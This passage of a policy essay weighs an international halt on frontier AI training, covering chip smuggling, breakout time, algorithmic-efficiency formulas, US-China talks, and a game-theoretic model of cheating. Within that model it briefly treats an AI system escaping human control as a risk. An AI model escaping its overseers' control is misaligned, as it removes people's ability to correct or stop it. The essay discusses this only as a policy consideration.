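Another objection, from a commenter on Krueger's post, is that safety testing leaves development to companies that everyone can see, while under a pause "it will be done by rogue actors or in secret". A halt would remove the most visible developers, but a secret project could not sell its model to the public, advertise for staff or raise money from investors, so there would be far fewer projects, and most would be smaller. Government projects would be the exception, because governments can pay for them without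 customers and hide them behind military secrecy. A halt would therefore have to be especially good at catching governments.

### Breakout time

In arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to build a banned weapon after deciding to break its promise. The time is useful only if other countries can notice the breach, agree on a response and act before it runs out.

A country that kept its data centres could violate a halt quickly. Krueger says training a more powerful model might take months, and adapting an existing one, or using it in a forbidden way, might take days or even seconds. He expects a violator would need years to rebuild the chips and factories if they were gone. Suppose other governments needed two months to confirm a violation and four more to agree on sanctions. A three-month training run would finish before they agreed, but if rebuilding took ten years,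 they would still have nine and a half years to stop it.

The ten years apply only to a country with no chips left. A government that had hidden a few thousand chips could start training immediately. Engineers would also still know how to run the factories after they closed, so a country that had recently dismantled its chip industry could probably rebuild it faster than a country that had never had one could build it.

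### How many chips could a country hide?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had still brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Court cases and press reports cover almost 300,000 of these chips, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

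One percent of the smuggled chips would be 6,600 H100s. At the speeds used earlier for the draft treaty's 16-chip limit, they would take roughly two to four days to perform 10^24 operations, the point at which the treaty bans training, and six to fifteen months to reach 10^26, the threshold in California's law. A government that hid this many chips could therefore break out in about a year, even if every chip factory had closed.

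Smuggling under export controls is an imperfect guide to cheating under a treaty. Chinese officials had no reason to look for the banned chips, because selling them is legal inside China, but a treaty would give them a reason. Most of the world's AI chips are also easy to find. Five American companies owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

But the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and Nvidia will probably ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, about as much as the world had at the start of the year. If inspectors found 99 percent of a stock equivalent to 45 million H100s, they would still miss the equivalent of 450,000. This growth supports Krueger's warning about delay.

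Someone might be able to cheat without hiding any chips. The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored buildings, so a thousand sites with 16 each could all look legal. If their owners linked the chips over the internet, they would perform 10^24 operations in one to three weeks, even if slow connections cut their speed by nine-tenths. The chips would cost about $500 million, which a government could afford but a hobbyist could not. Inspectors would need to look for coordinated purchases and unusual traffic between sites, as well as for large buildings.

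### China's own chips

Cutting off foreign chips would not stop China from developing AI, because it makes its own. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but they are much weaker than Nvidia's. Their combined computing power would equal that of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei is limited mainly by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. If it had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

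China's chip output looks small in a race, at 4 percent of America's, but it still amounts to 880,000 H100s, which would be more than enough to train a model banned under a halt. A halt would therefore need China's consent, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

Export controls also show how hard it is to stop some factories and spare others. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, described two SMIC buildings connected by an automated track that carried silicon wafers between them. American rules restricted the building that made AI chips but let the other import equipment for older kinds of chips. Inspectors would have trouble enforcing a treaty that made the same distinction, which is a good argument for Krueger's simpler rule. But closing both buildings would also stop the supply of ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so China would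 lose more by agreeing.

### Models that people already have

A halt could not recall open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, and people could keep modifying their copies. Krueger told Democracy Now! that it is "incredibly difficult" to stop a model from spreading once it exists. He added that it would help if a developer could prove that it had destroyed every copy of a model's weights, but there is no established way to prove this.

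Adapting a model to a new task takes a small fraction of the computing needed to train it. So governments could not take away the abilities of the best open-weight model available when a halt began, and developers could probably improve it somewhat with better scaffolds and further training. The best closed models would pose a similar problem if someone stole their weights.

### How long a limit on computing would last

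Better training methods would make any fixed limit on computing less strict each year. Suppose a dangerous system would take *M* times as many operations as the limit allows, and the number required falls by a factor of *g* each year. The limit then prevents such a system for this many years:

ln(*M*) ÷ ln(*g*)

If the system needs 100 times the permitted computing, the limit lasts about 4.2 years at the threefold yearly improvement the draft treaty assumes, or two years if the improvement is tenfold a year.

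Estimates of *g* vary widely. The threefold figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 3.5. An Epoch AI newsletter reviewing the evidence gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 from more recent models, with a projection of about 20 for the following year.

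| Yearly improvement | Source of the figure | Time until a hundredfold margin disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | The estimate in the draft treaty | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 2 years |
| 20 times | MIRI's forecast | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | MIRI's highest estimate | 1.1 years |

Scher and colleagues wrote the draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). If MIRI's later forecast is right, the treaty's limits would last just over a third as long as the threefold figure implies, unless the ban on research worked.

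The highest estimates probably exaggerate the danger under a halt, because they measure how quickly developers catch up with something that already exists. One way to catch up with less computing is distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of the computing. Nobody can distil a superintelligent model until one exists, so the first developer to build one would have to rely on improvements that work without a larger model to copy.

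#### Would fewer chips slow the improvement?

The formula assumes that efficiency would improve as fast under a halt as it does now, but it might not, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with old and new methods. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older design for language models, at 10^15 operations and about 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

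Earlier research had estimated that improvements between 2012 and 2023 together made training 22,000 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs. They attribute most of the rest to a few methods whose benefits grow with scale. A developer who found a similar method during a halt would gain less from it in a small training run than in a large one, and might not notice its value. Some ideas also look good in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a researcher without chips would have trouble choosing which ideas to pursue.

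If a halt cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the hundredfold margin would last more than eleven years instead of four. This is the best technical argument for limiting computing, but the evidence for it is thin, because Gundlach and colleagues used very small models and extrapolated to training runs about 100,000 times larger. Part of the progress also comes from better training data, which people might keep improving without many chips. Approved models could speed up the research too.

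#### Cheaper to use is not cheaper to train

The price of using a model has also fallen quickly, but a halt would affect it differently. Stronger competition or cheaper chips lower the price even if training takes as many operations as before. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one group of researchers tried to remove both effects from the price of using open-weight models and found that efficiency had improved about threefold a year.

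If running a given model comes to take a tenth as much computing, somebody with hidden chips may be able to run many more agents on it. That makes existing models more dangerous in the wrong hands, but it doesn't reduce the computing needed to train a new one. A limit on training wouldn't address the danger from existing models, so governments would also need other measures, such as checks on who rents chips.

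### If America stopped, would China win?

In August 2026 President Trump said he didn't want to restrict American AI companies and then "come in second to China", in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast. He also said China had "virtually no controls", although Chinese companies need official approval before offering a chatbot to the public.

Trump's argument is strong against a halt by the United States alone. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. Even a deal between the two countries would gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere, because a developer in a third country would eventually reach the same level. But Trump's argument doesn't count against a treaty that stops everyone, if governments can check that it is working.

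Xi Jinping and Donald Trump have taken small steps towards an agreement. When they met at the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI to remain "under human control" while Trump resisted new limits (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*). They agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) adds that they would discuss a way to notify each other of incidents, but that Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". In Shenzhen in November they agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

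These steps are far from a halt, but they resemble the first stage of the plan by Scher and colleagues, which starts with confidence-building and openness. Xi's words are weak evidence that China would accept limits on itself, because China is behind in chips and would benefit from an American slowdown whatever Xi thinks about the danger.

The United States and China would also prefer different kinds of halt. If everyone stopped training but kept their chips, the United States would still have most of the world's AI computing power, an advantage it would lose if everyone gave up their chips. China might therefore prefer Krueger's original plan, but it would have to close the domestic chip industry it has spent years building and trust that the United States and its allies would not reopen their more advanced factories first.

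#### Would either side gain from cheating?

The answer depends on what a government expects to happen if it succeeds. Let *V* be the value to that government of being the only one with superintelligence, *L* the loss if the system escapes control, and *p* the probability that it does. If nobody would catch the government in time, cheating pays when:

*p* < *V* ÷ (*V* + *L*)

If a leader thinks losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, they have reason to cheat only if the chance of losing control is below 10 percent. If they think the two matter equally, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

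If leaders expected AI to escape control, each would want to hold back as long as the others did, and inspections could give them enough confidence to do so. If they expected to keep control, each would want to cheat even if the others complied, and only the threat of being caught and punished would stop them. Krueger's own view makes cheating a serious problem, because he can't assume that every government would be afraid to build AI. He doesn't think alignment is hopeless, so he accepts that AI could give one country or company control over the future.

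Better safety research could therefore make a halt less stable. If scientists announced during the halt that they had nearly solved alignment, *p* would fall and cheating would look more attractive. That is a good reason for governments to agree in advance on how to end a halt, so that they have a legal way to use what they have learned.

### Nuclear weapons and human cloning

Krueger considers nuclear weapons a good comparison, though a "highly imperfect" one. Both technologies could kill enormous numbers of people, and both depend on physical ingredients that governments can track. A frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips, and a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so international restraint can last for decades without being perfect.

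The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fails in several ways. The treaty allowed five countries to keep their bombs, whereas a halt would have to bind the countries leading in AI first. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but they can't easily tell from outside a building what calculations its chips are doing. AI models can also be downloaded, and they earn companies billions of dollars a year, unlike nuclear weapons. Krueger mentions one difference in his favour, that nobody has yet built the AI he wants to ban, whereas the United States had already built the bomb in 1945.

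A long breakout time gives other governments an opportunity to act, but they may decide that acting is too dangerous, especially against a country as powerful as China. North Korea expelled inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments failed to stop it in the almost four years between the expulsion and the test.

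In the August interview, the host asked Krueger to compare a halt with the worldwide ban on human cloning, but no binding worldwide ban exists. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, by 84 votes to 34, and many countries have banned cloning to produce a child. As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person, which shows that countries sometimes hold back without inspectors or a treaty.

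But the restraint on cloning is easy to keep, because few people want a clone and a country that produced some would gain neither military power nor much money. A violation would also do limited harm. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke a similar taboo in 2018 by editing the genes of human embryos that became babies, and a court later sent him to prison. If somebody secretly built a dangerous AI, punishing them afterwards might be too late.

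### What the public wants

Krueger hopes that public pressure will make governments act. In an Associated Press-NORC poll of American adults published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which is Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

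People can believe that AI is moving too fast without wanting a halt. According to its headline, a CBS News poll in September found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*). But Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for Sanders and Casar's bill that same month.

The two results may be compatible, because people can support a temporary pause and a ban on superintelligence while wanting ordinary AI to keep improving. The answers also depend on what the pollster mentions. Someone who supports a pause when asked about losing control might change their mind on learning that Krueger's original plan would take away the chips that most chatbots run on. A poll that mentioned this would better test support for his plan.

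Krueger thinks public opinion could change quickly. He argues that there is probably only a narrow range of concern in which people care enough to demand serious rules but are not yet so alarmed that getting rid of AI chips looks moderate. He expects that once people take the danger seriously, they will prefer a halt because it is simple, because they don't trust experts or governments to control such powerful systems, and because many don't want to become obsolete even if AI is safe.

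The October poll suggests the range is wider than he thinks. Three months after the break-in at Hugging Face, most Americans were already worried, but the CBS poll suggests they still wanted something between doing nothing and stopping. A worse incident might change that, and governments that had already drafted a treaty would be better able to act on the change. But a frightened American public might demand a halt while China's government did not, and the United States would then have to choose between stopping alone and carrying on against its voters' wishes.
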